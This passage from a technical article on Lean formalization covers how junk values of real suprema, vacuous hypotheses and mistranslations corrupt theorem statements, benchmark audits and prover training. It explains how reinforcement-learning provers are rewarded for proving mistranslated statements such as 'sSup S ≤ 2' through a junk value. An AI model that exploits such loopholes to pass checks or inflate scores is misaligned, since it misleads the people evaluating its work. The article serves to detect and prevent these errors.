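A lower bound on a supremum can also be stated without `sSup`. "The supremum is at least 2" becomes "for every b < 2, some x in s is larger than b". This holds for [1, ∞), although `2 ≤ sSup s` is false there, and it fails for ∅. Mathlib's lemma `Real.le_sSup_iff` gives nearly the same equivalence for sets that are nonempty and bounded above. The natural way to state that the supremum is exactly 5 is `IsLUB s 5`, or `IsGreatest s 5` if 5 has to be a maximum.

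The same approach repairs the definition of `IsOptimal` in the section on optimization. For a feasible point a, `IsLeast (f '' F) (f a)` holds exactly when a is a minimizer. With this definition, the problem of minimizing x over ℝ correctly has no optimal point.

### When no such number exists

A relation can cause a new problem when it appears as a hypothesis. ℝ has no least upper bound, so anything follows from the assumption that m is one:

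```lean
example (m : ℝ) (h : IsLUB (Set.univ : Set ℝ) m) : m ≤ -1000 := by
  obtain ⟨x, hx⟩ := exists_gt m
  exact absurd (h.1 (Set.mem_univ x)) (not_le.mpr hx)
```

The proof takes a number x larger than m, which contradicts the assumption that m is an upper bound. The same proof would work for m ≥ 1000. A theorem whose hypotheses can't all hold is called vacuous. But with `sSup`, both claims are provably false, because the junk value is 0.

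A list of mostly number-theoretic problems from the American Institute of Mathematics contains a statement of this form. Waring's problem asks how many kth powers it takes to write every large number as their sum. Let S be the set of all s such that every sufficiently large n is the sum of s positive kth powers. The conjecture is that the least element of S is at most 4k, and the list has it, for positive k, as

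```lean
∀ m : ℕ, IsLeast S m → m ≤ 4 * k
```

If S were empty, this would be true whatever the bound. Here are some alternatives:

| Statement | If S is empty |
|---|---|
| `∀ m, IsLeast S m → m ≤ 4 * k` | true |
| `sInf S ≤ 4 * k` | true, because the infimum is 0 |
| `∃ m, IsLeast S m ∧ m ≤ 4 * k` | false |
| `∃ s ∈ S, s ≤ 4 * k` | false |

Every nonempty set of natural numbers has a least element, so the four statements are equivalent when S is nonempty. That is the case here. For squares, S contains 5, by an argument that uses Lagrange's theorem. By that theorem, every positive whole number is a sum of one to four positive squares. For n ≥ 170, write n − 169 in this way. Since

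169 = 13² = 5² + 12² = 3² + 4² + 12² = 1² + 2² + 8² + 10²,

one can add the missing 169 as one, two, three or four squares, whichever makes the total five. For higher powers, classical results of Hardy and Littlewood imply that S is nonempty.

The institute's version is therefore not vacuous, but a small slip could have made it so. If it had required every n, not just every large n, to be a sum of s positive kth powers, no s would qualify, because a sum of one or more positive powers can't be 0 and the empty sum is not 1. The set would be empty, and the supposedly open problem would have a proof of a few lines. With the relation in the conclusion, the same slip would make the statement false, and a failed proof attempt might reveal the mistake.

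A claim that assumes `IsLeast` can be vacuously true even for a nonempty bounded set of reals. The open interval (3, 4) has no least element, so "every least element of (3, 4) is at most 1" is true. The same claim with `IsGLB` is false, because the greatest lower bound of (3, 4) is 3.

Relations in hypotheses are less of a problem in a library's lemmas, because anyone who applies `IsLUB.mono` must first prove that the numbers are least upper bounds. Nobody later applies the final statement of a project or an open problem, so nobody has to supply that proof.

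### Tests that a reviewer can run

The most direct test is to prove companion lemmas stating that each set in the theorem is nonempty and bounded. The institute's list has a problem about packing unit squares into a square of side r, where the largest number of squares is `sSup` of a set of natural numbers. The conjecture is that this number differs from r² by less than about √r. The statement does not assume that the set is bounded, but it is, because the squares may not overlap and their total area is at most r². The set is also nonempty, since one can always pack zero squares.

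The note above the theorem gives the area argument in words. A companion lemma stating that the set is bounded would let Lean check that argument for the set as formally defined. If the author had forgotten the condition that the squares don't overlap, any number of them could lie on top of each other once r ≥ 1. The supremum would then be 0 and the difference −r². The reviewer would notice the omission because the boundedness lemma could not be proved.

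A reviewer can also try to prove the junk case by choosing an empty or unbounded set that the hypotheses allow, replacing its supremum with 0, and comparing the result with the textbook claim. When a hypothesis states the supremum as a relation, the reviewer can try to prove that no number satisfies the relation.

Automated provers can search for unwanted proofs. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems with a benchmark of 200 Lean statements, runs automated probes on its yes/no questions with different answers filled in, and no probe proves or refutes a statement. A failed search is weaker evidence than a companion lemma, because the prover may have missed a proof. Language-model reviewers can get similar instructions. Long and colleagues tell theirs to check nonemptiness, and the reviewer in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) looks for failures due to junk values.

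Evaluating a statement on a known example can expose other kinds of error. The institute's list includes Lehmer's question, whether any integer polynomial has a Mahler measure strictly between 1 and that of Lehmer's polynomial, about 1.17628. The Mahler measure is a kind of size computed from a polynomial's roots. The list includes the value for Lehmer's polynomial as a separate theorem "for sanity checking". If the formal definition wrongly gave this polynomial a measure of 1, no number could lie strictly between the two, and the answer would trivially be no. That theorem would rule this out, but so far its proof is only a placeholder.

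In the list's version of Waring's problem, the least element of S for squares is 5, because numbers such as 2, 8, 32 and 128 aren't sums of four positive squares. Textbooks give 4 because they allow 0² as a summand. The comment in the Lean file specifies positive powers, so the formal statement matches it, and 5 is still less than 4k = 8.

Another problem on the list concerns the sequence that starts with 2 and continues with the largest prime factor of 1 plus the product of all earlier terms. It should begin 2, 3, 7, 43, but the Lean version begins 2, 2, 3, 7, 43. The Lean definition adds 1 twice, so its second term is the largest prime factor of 4, which is 2. Computing the first two terms is enough to find this error. The theorem is only about which primes appear, and the extra 2 doesn't change that.

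Proving the whole theorem also tests its statement. Reservoir's *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, encourage people to formalize solutions for this reason. This test exposes false statements, but not misleading but provable ones such as `lp_duality`.

### Non-vacuity tests in AutoIP

Clason and colleagues routinely include such tests in AutoIP, their Lean library for linear regularization theory. This theory is about recovering an unknown quantity from indirect and noisy measurements. The library has about 22,300 lines of Lean, plus 13,250 lines of tests. The team wrote the informal statements, and AI agents wrote the Lean code. Each informal statement has one file with its formal version, so a reviewer can compare the two without reading proofs.

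The team adds hypotheses to guard against Mathlib's junk values. They also try not to introduce new junk values, so they define each function only on its natural domain. They learned the value of this rule from the Moore–Penrose inverse of an operator T, which sends y to the shortest x that brings Tx as close to y as possible. In infinite dimensions, some y have no such x.

The agents' first version returned 0 for those y. As a result, the function was not linear on its whole input type, and every use of it needed a proof that y was in the domain. The team replaced it with a linear map whose type includes the domain, a change that took the agents several hours of computing. This is the same choice as between `sSup` and `supOf`. The restricted-domain version was easier to use here because one definition could hold the facts that users would otherwise have to prove repeatedly.

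For the non-vacuity tests, a program that uses no AI generates two tasks for every formal statement, one to find an example in which the hypotheses hold and one to find an example in which they fail. The theorem is vacuous if the first task is impossible. If the second is impossible, the hypotheses are always true and may look more restrictive than they are. AI agents then have to prove that their examples work. AutoIP has 503 of these tasks.

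The tests exposed a problem in a theorem from a standard textbook and from Clason's own lecture notes. The theorem gives a condition under which a reconstruction method converges to the correct answer as the noise level δ goes to 0. In a simple case, the condition is that the method's worst error is at most c√(δρ) for every unknown x in a certain set of size ρ. The same c has to work for every ρ > 0.

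The zero vector belongs to all of these sets. With c = 2 and δ = 0.01, its reconstruction error must be at most 0.2 for ρ = 1 and at most 0.002 for ρ = 0.0001. The bound goes to 0 as ρ does, so the method must return exactly 0 for all data within δ of 0. Tikhonov regularization, one of the most common methods, returns 0 only when the data are exactly 0, so it can't satisfy the condition except in a trivial space.

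An agent first completed the task with the zero operator on a space that contains only 0, and nobody noticed a problem. When the team later required nontrivial examples, this was the only theorem for which the agents kept the zero operator. An agent's review explained why, and the team removed the theorem. The theorem is true, but the lecture notes apply it to methods that don't meet its condition. The convergence results that the notes derive from it are also true, and the agents had proved them in Lean without it.

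The worst error in this theorem is itself a supremum over all data within δ of the exact data. If we defined it with Mathlib's real `sSup`, a method with unbounded error would have a worst error of 0 and would appear to meet the condition.

Junk values can also make a non-vacuity test pass when it should fail. Suppose a theorem about a set s of reals assumes that `sSup s = 0` and that every element of s is at least 1. No set satisfies both assumptions in ordinary mathematics, but [1, ∞) does in Lean, so the theorem passes even a test that requires a nontrivial example.

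### Which tests find a missing hypothesis

Clason and colleagues had to correct the `finrank` lemma from the first section because it left out every infinite-dimensional V. The non-vacuity tests would not have caught this error. The lemma's hypothesis holds when U is {0} and V is a line, and it fails when U and V are the same line, so both tasks are easy.

They also considered Armstrong's workflow, in which agents match each formal hypothesis with a part of the informal text. That wouldn't have helped, because the informal lemma does assume dim U < dim V. Evaluating the formal hypothesis for an infinite-dimensional V would have worked, because it becomes dim U < 0, which is impossible.

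The same is true of real suprema. The table applies the tests to three statements that do not assume the supremum exists. The first is false, the second leaves out unbounded sets, and the third, `lp_duality`, includes cases in which the textbook equation fails.

| Test | `sSup s ≤ 5 → ∀ x ∈ s, x ≤ 5` | `1 < sSup s → ∃ x ∈ s, 1 < x` | `lp_duality` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the statement | impossible | passes | passes |
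| Find examples where the hypotheses hold and fail | passes with {1} and {6} | passes with {2} and {0} | no hypotheses to test |
| Prove that the sets are nonempty and bounded | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Try a junk case | ℕ is a counterexample | ℕ is left out, because 1 < 0 is false | 0 = 0, but −∞ ≠ +∞ on paper |

Only the last two tests expose all three statements. Testing a known example does so only if its set is empty or unbounded, and people tend to choose sets that have a supremum.

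The companion lemmas would be fairly easy to automate. A program like AutoIP's could find each real `sSup` in a statement and generate the tasks of proving that its set is nonempty and bounded. Some functions, such as `finrank`, `limsup` and `Metric.diam`, are defined using a supremum or infimum, so the program would also have to look inside definitions or have a list of these functions.

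## Automated provers and the errors found in formal benchmarks

An automated prover is a program, now usually built on a language model, that receives a Lean statement and tries to write a proof. Developers use Lean to train and score provers because it checks proofs without human help. But Lean checks only the proof, so if a problem is mistranslated into Lean, a prover can be rewarded for proving the wrong statement or penalized for failing to prove a false one.

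### How a proof earns a reward

A benchmark problem is usually a Lean theorem with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should be. The prover replaces `sorry` with a proof, and its score is the share of problems whose proofs Lean accepts. Reinforcement learning uses the same check as its training signal. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely.

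*Seed-Prover 1.5* describes a ByteDance prover trained with a reward of 1 if Lean accepts a complete proof and −1 otherwise. During an attempt, the model can check one lemma at a time, search Mathlib and run Python programs. Over more than 1,000 training steps, its success rate on the training statements rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. This rate includes every Lean statement the model proved, whether or not the statement matched its source.

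### One mistranslated inequality

Suppose a textbook asks for a proof that the infimum of x + 1/x over positive x is at least 2. This is true because x + 1/x − 2 = (x − 1)²/x, which is never negative. A translator mixes up the two kinds of bound and writes that the supremum is at most 2. That is false, since x = 3 already gives about 3.33, and the values grow without limit. But Lean accepts a proof:

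```lean
example : sSup {y : ℝ | ∃ x : ℝ, 0 < x ∧ y = x + 1 / x} ≤ 2 := by
  have h : ¬BddAbove {y : ℝ | ∃ x : ℝ, 0 < x ∧ y = x + 1 / x} := by
    rintro ⟨b, hb⟩
    have hpos : 0 < |b| + 1 := by positivity
    have h1 : |b| + 1 + 1 / (|b| + 1) ≤ b := hb ⟨|b| + 1, hpos, rfl⟩
    have h2 : 0 < 1 / (|b| + 1) := by positivity
    linarith [le_abs_self b]
  rw [Real.sSup_of_not_bddAbove h]
  norm_num
```

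Most of the proof shows that no number b is an upper bound, because the value at x = |b| + 1 is larger than b. The set is therefore unbounded above, so its real supremum is the junk value 0, and 0 ≤ 2. This proof receives the full reward, as a proof of the textbook's inequality would, but it never uses the square (x − 1)², which the exercise was meant to practise. The reward instead trains the model to show that a set is unbounded, which is useful in Lean but has little to do with the problem.

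Small changes to the statement give different results. In the table, S is the set of all x + 1/x with x > 0.

| Lean statement | On paper | In Lean | Best possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `2 ≤ sInf S` | true | true | 1 |
| `sSup S ≤ 2` | false | true, because 0 ≤ 2 | 1 |
| `2 ≤ sSup S` | true | false, because 2 > 0 | −1 |
| `2 ≤ ⨅ x > (0 : ℝ), (x + 1 / x)` | true | false, because 2 > 0 | −1 |

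The last row fails even though it looks like the most natural translation of the textbook's sentence. The restricted notation contributes a 0 for every x that isn't positive, so no proof exists. Every attempt therefore scores −1, and a benchmark counts the problem as a failure for even the best prover.

Training sets often go through a filter that removes some of these statements. Seed-Prover 1.5's training set excluded every statement that an earlier version of the model had proved more than three times, because it was too easy, and every statement that the earlier version couldn't prove at all. The first rule would probably remove `sSup S ≤ 2`. The second removes false statements, along with true ones that are too hard. Neither would reliably remove `lp_duality`, the version of strong duality that also covers pairs of infeasible programs, because its proof includes all of the ordinary theorem,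 which makes it hard enough to keep and still provable.

Stricter proof checking doesn't help either. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean sometimes let `apply?` report success although the checker had never received a finished proof. At least three proofs claimed for the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Newer versions of Lean have fixed it, and the tool Comparator now checks which axioms a proof uses. The proof above would pass any such test because it is valid.

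### An audit of five benchmarks

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for faulty statements in five widely used benchmarks. They wrote programs that search each statement for typical hazards. For example, when a program finds a division a/b, it tries to prove b ≠ 0 from the hypotheses and warns if it can't. Other programs look for contradictory hypotheses or search for a counterexample.

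The audit covered 13 versions of the five benchmarks, with a total of 10,318 statements, many of which occur in several versions. It produced 4,833 warnings. Lean could certify a defect, such as a counterexample, for 398 of them. The table leaves out a subset of FormalMath and a corrected version of ProofNet.

| Benchmark | Problems | Statements | Warnings | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
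| FormalMath | olympiad to undergraduate | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | competitions and textbooks | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | undergraduate textbooks | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | olympiad level | 244 to 488 each | 37 to 193 each | 0 to 13 each |
| CombiBench | combinatorics | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 42 were justified, so a warning isn't necessarily an error. Half of the certified defects, 199, are axiom declarations in ProverBench rather than mistranslations. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a prover could cite them.

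One of their examples from FormalMath shows how an empty set can make a problem worthless. The problem concerns a sequence a(1), a(2), … in which, for every positive n, the sum of a(d) over the divisors d of n is 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides a(n). The Lean version forgot the word "positive", so its hypothesis also covers n = 0. Mathlib gives 0 no divisors, which makes the sum 0, whereas 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis is therefore contradictory:

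```lean
example (a : ℕ → ℕ) (h : ∀ n : ℕ, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) : False := by
  have h0 := h 0
  simp at h0
```

A prover that finds these two lines can prove the benchmark's theorem without any number theory.

Defects can also make a problem impossible. One problem in CombiBench is to prove that, for any 997 points in the plane, the midpoints between pairs of them include at least 1,991 different points. The first Lean version didn't require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the statement is false.

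To measure the effect on scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified defects by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, and after the correction they solved 3 and 2 respectively. These are small numbers from small models, but an increase is expected because the originals had no proofs. Pass rates fell, however, when the team replaced ProofNet with its corrected version, because many of the original statements were weaker than the textbook exercises.

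False statements lower a prover's score and trivial ones raise it, so the two effects can cancel. Suppose a benchmark has 90 sound statements, 5 false ones and 5 trivial ones, and a prover solves half of the sound statements and all of the trivial ones. It solves 50 of the 100 statements, and its score of 50% equals its rate on the sound statements alone, so a reader cannot tell from the score that a tenth of the benchmark is defective.

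Language models can find errors that a fixed program misses, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave several models 92 problems with known labels and asked about six kinds of error in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its reports were right. GPT-5.2 found 91%, and 24% of its reports were right. A person therefore had to read about three or four reports for every real error. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

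### Errors repaired in a collection of research problems

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors. Of these, 1,642 are open research problems and 2,923 are research results already proved on paper. The rest are textbook results, tests and supporting lemmas.

Contributors have fixed 291 mistranslations in the collection so far:

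| Cause | Number fixed |
|---|---|
| The translation misrepresented the source, for example by omitting a hypothesis | 140 |
| The translator missed a subtlety of Lean's types or operations | 103 |
| The source relied on an unstated convention | 23 |
| The source itself was wrong or misquoted | 16 |
| Lean read the syntax differently from what the translator meant | 9 |

Automated provers found some of these errors. AlphaProof, a DeepMind prover, regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in the collection, and most of its successes reveal mistranslations. A quick proof of a famous open problem is suspicious, so the maintainers inspect every such result by hand. If someone had listed `sSup S ≤ 2` as an open problem, this check would have exposed the error within minutes. The same quick proof would look normal in a set of textbook exercises, so nobody would read it.

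Problem 728 from the list of Paul Erdős's problems shows what such an inspection can find. As stated in its source, the question was whether for all positive ε and C there are whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b larger than εn, such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! and a + b > n + C log n. The choice n = 1 and b = a + 1 works for every a > ε, because the logarithm is then 0 and (2a)! divided by a!·(a + 1)! is a Catalan number, which is always whole. The intended question also has an upper limit on a + b, which rules this out. *Formal Conjectures* now includes the limit.

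*Seed-Prover 1.5* lists problem 728 among 15 Erdős problems that its prover solved, without specifying which version of the problem it used, though its developers say they left out problems where a mistranslation meant they had proved only a trivial version. Problem 124 is also on that list, and accounts disagree about a proof of it by another prover, Aristotle. Ammanamanchi and colleagues attribute Aristotle's success to a formulation weaker than the one Erdős intended. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof didn't use it.

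The maintainers released a fixed test set of 100 statements, drawn from everything except the open problems, and then audited all of it. They found 14 unfaithful statements and treat this number as a minimum. Seven are still reasonable problems of at least the intended difficulty, three are weaker than intended, and four have no proof, so the best possible score is 96%.

The maintainers conclude that these errors have little effect on their results. That seems right for the overall scores but is less clear for the ranking. Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean solved 68%, and AlphaProof Nexus, a newer DeepMind system, solved 66%. The three weakened statements could account for this two-statement difference.

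The collection has also become a reference for major claims. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. Its Lean proof uses the statement from *Formal Conjectures*, changing only things like imports and notation. Other people wrote the statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. But any error in the statement would carry over to the result.

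### How many of the errors involve a supremum

Neither the audit nor *Formal Conjectures* counts errors with suprema, infima or limits superior separately, so the figure of 14 unfaithful statements in 100 is not specific to suprema. An overlooked junk value would most naturally belong to the 103 errors about Lean's types and operations, but the published table doesn't divide these further.

Among the repairs that *Formal Conjectures* shows in detail, one involves a limsup. In Erdős problem 1054, one lists the divisors of a number m from the smallest upwards and adds up the first few, and f(n) is the smallest m that can give the total n in this way. The problem asks, among other things, whether the limsup of f(n)/n is infinite. The first line below has the form of the faulty version, and the second that of the repair:

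```lean
limsup (fun n => (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤) atTop
limsup (fun n => (f n : EReal) / n) atTop = ⊤
```

In the first line, the equation is inside the function, so Lean takes the limsup of a sequence of propositions, "f(1)/1 is infinite", "f(2)/2 is infinite" and so on. Lean accepts this because propositions form a complete lattice, with false below true. The limsup is true only if infinitely many of the propositions are. Each f(n) is a finite number, so all the propositions are false, and the open question has the trivial answer "no".

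The error is a misplaced parenthesis and is unrelated to junk values, which the translator avoided by working in `EReal`.

The audit's catalogue of faulty benchmark statements contains no supremum, infimum or limsup. The most similar entries involve least elements. One is an olympiad problem in CombiBench about an infinite periodic word whose smallest period N is larger than 2ⁿ. The Lean version required that no number below N be a period, but 0 is always a period in Lean, because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, and a model proved the theorem from the contradiction.

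Another problem asks for the smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9. The answer is 5. The Lean version uses natural-number division, which rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 for every n below 9. The smallest n is then 9, which makes the Lean statement false.

The documented mistakes with real suprema and infima, such as Degenne's seminorm that was always 0, come from libraries. Benchmarks may also contain such mistakes, since the audit's programs don't check for them. In the statement about x + 1/x, the programs could at most warn about the division 1/x, which would be a false alarm because x is positive. They would miss the supremum.

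The nonemptiness and boundedness checks suggested in the previous section would probably raise more false alarms than the existing checks do. The programs rely on the available hypotheses, simplification and linear arithmetic with whole numbers to prove that a denominator isn't 0. These methods succeed for about 60% of the conditions that hold. Proving that a set of reals is bounded often requires finding a bound first, as with the set of x for which x³ + x ≤ 10. People or language models would have to sort through the remaining warnings.

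*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classifies mistranslations more finely, into 28 types. Two of them bear directly on suprema: misunderstanding infinity, and confusing a bound with a value that the function attains. For example, the infimum of 1 + 1/x over positive x is 1, but no x attains it, so using `IsLeast` instead of `IsGLB` to state this would be an error of the second type.

The error types specific to Lean cover only whole-number operations that round or cut off, and symbols that Lean groups in an unexpected order. The junk value of a real supremum fits neither type. The classification would presumably record the x + 1/x error as a confusion of two operations, which is correct but doesn't explain why the false statement has a proof.

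Claude Sonnet 4 inserted the errors in *FormalRx* on purpose, so the paper's counts don't measure how common each type is. Wang and colleagues started from 17,825 pairs of informal and formal statements that they took to be correct. The model added errors of specified types, and 52,521 of the altered statements passed both Lean's compiler and a second check of the label. Some of the original pairs came from FormalMath, ProverBench and CombiBench, so a few of the supposedly correct statements may have had the defects that Ammanamanchi and colleagues found.

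A model trained on this data was better at detecting similar artificial errors than natural ones. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.88 on the artificial test set and 0.60 on a collection of errors from real translations. GPT-5-mini, which had no special training for the task, scored 0.74 on the same collection.

### A list of junk values for a language-model judge

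Seed-Prover 1.5 is designed to catch junk values while it plans a proof. For a hard theorem, one model writes a sketch of several unproved lemmas and an argument that derives the theorem from them. Lean can check the argument but not whether the lemmas are true, so a language model judges them first. If it finds a false lemma, the sketch gets a reward of −1.

The judge's instructions include a short catalogue of junk values:

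- subtraction of natural numbers, where 2 − 3 is 0
- division by zero
- the size of an infinite set, when the size has to be a natural number
- square roots of negative numbers, and logarithms of numbers that aren't positive
- derivatives of functions that aren't differentiable
- infinite sums and products that don't converge.

A separate instruction covers integrals that don't exist. The catalogue omits real suprema and infima, though it is labelled as non-exhaustive. It also wrongly names `Nat.encard` as a function that returns 0 for infinite sets. The Mathlib functions that do so are `Nat.card` and `Set.ncard`, while `Set.encard` correctly returns ⊤.

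The entry on infinite sums covers a special case of suprema, because a sum with no negative terms is the supremum of its finite partial sums. For 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, the partial sums are unbounded, and Lean gives both the sum and the supremum the value 0. Under the instructions, the judge must look for a hypothesis that the sum converges and reject a lemma if the value 0 makes it false. A rule for suprema could have the same form, with `Nonempty` and `BddAbove` as the hypotheses to look for.

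Even with such a rule, the judge would mainly catch one kind of error. It has to reject lemmas that are true in ordinary mathematics but false in Lean, such as `2 ≤ sSup S`. This makes sense for a proof sketch, because the prover would waste time on a lemma that has no proof. The opposite error, a lemma like `sSup S ≤ 2`, is less of a problem in a sketch, because the lemma has a proof and Lean still checks that the final theorem follows from it. It is dangerous when `sSup S ≤ 2` is the final theorem, and the judge's task doesn't include comparing that theorem with its source.

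It is also not known how much the catalogue helps, because *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports no comparison between judges with and without it. The prover alone solved 359 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate competition, and the complete system solved 580. But the complete system also had a model that writes informal proofs, the sketches and a much longer search.
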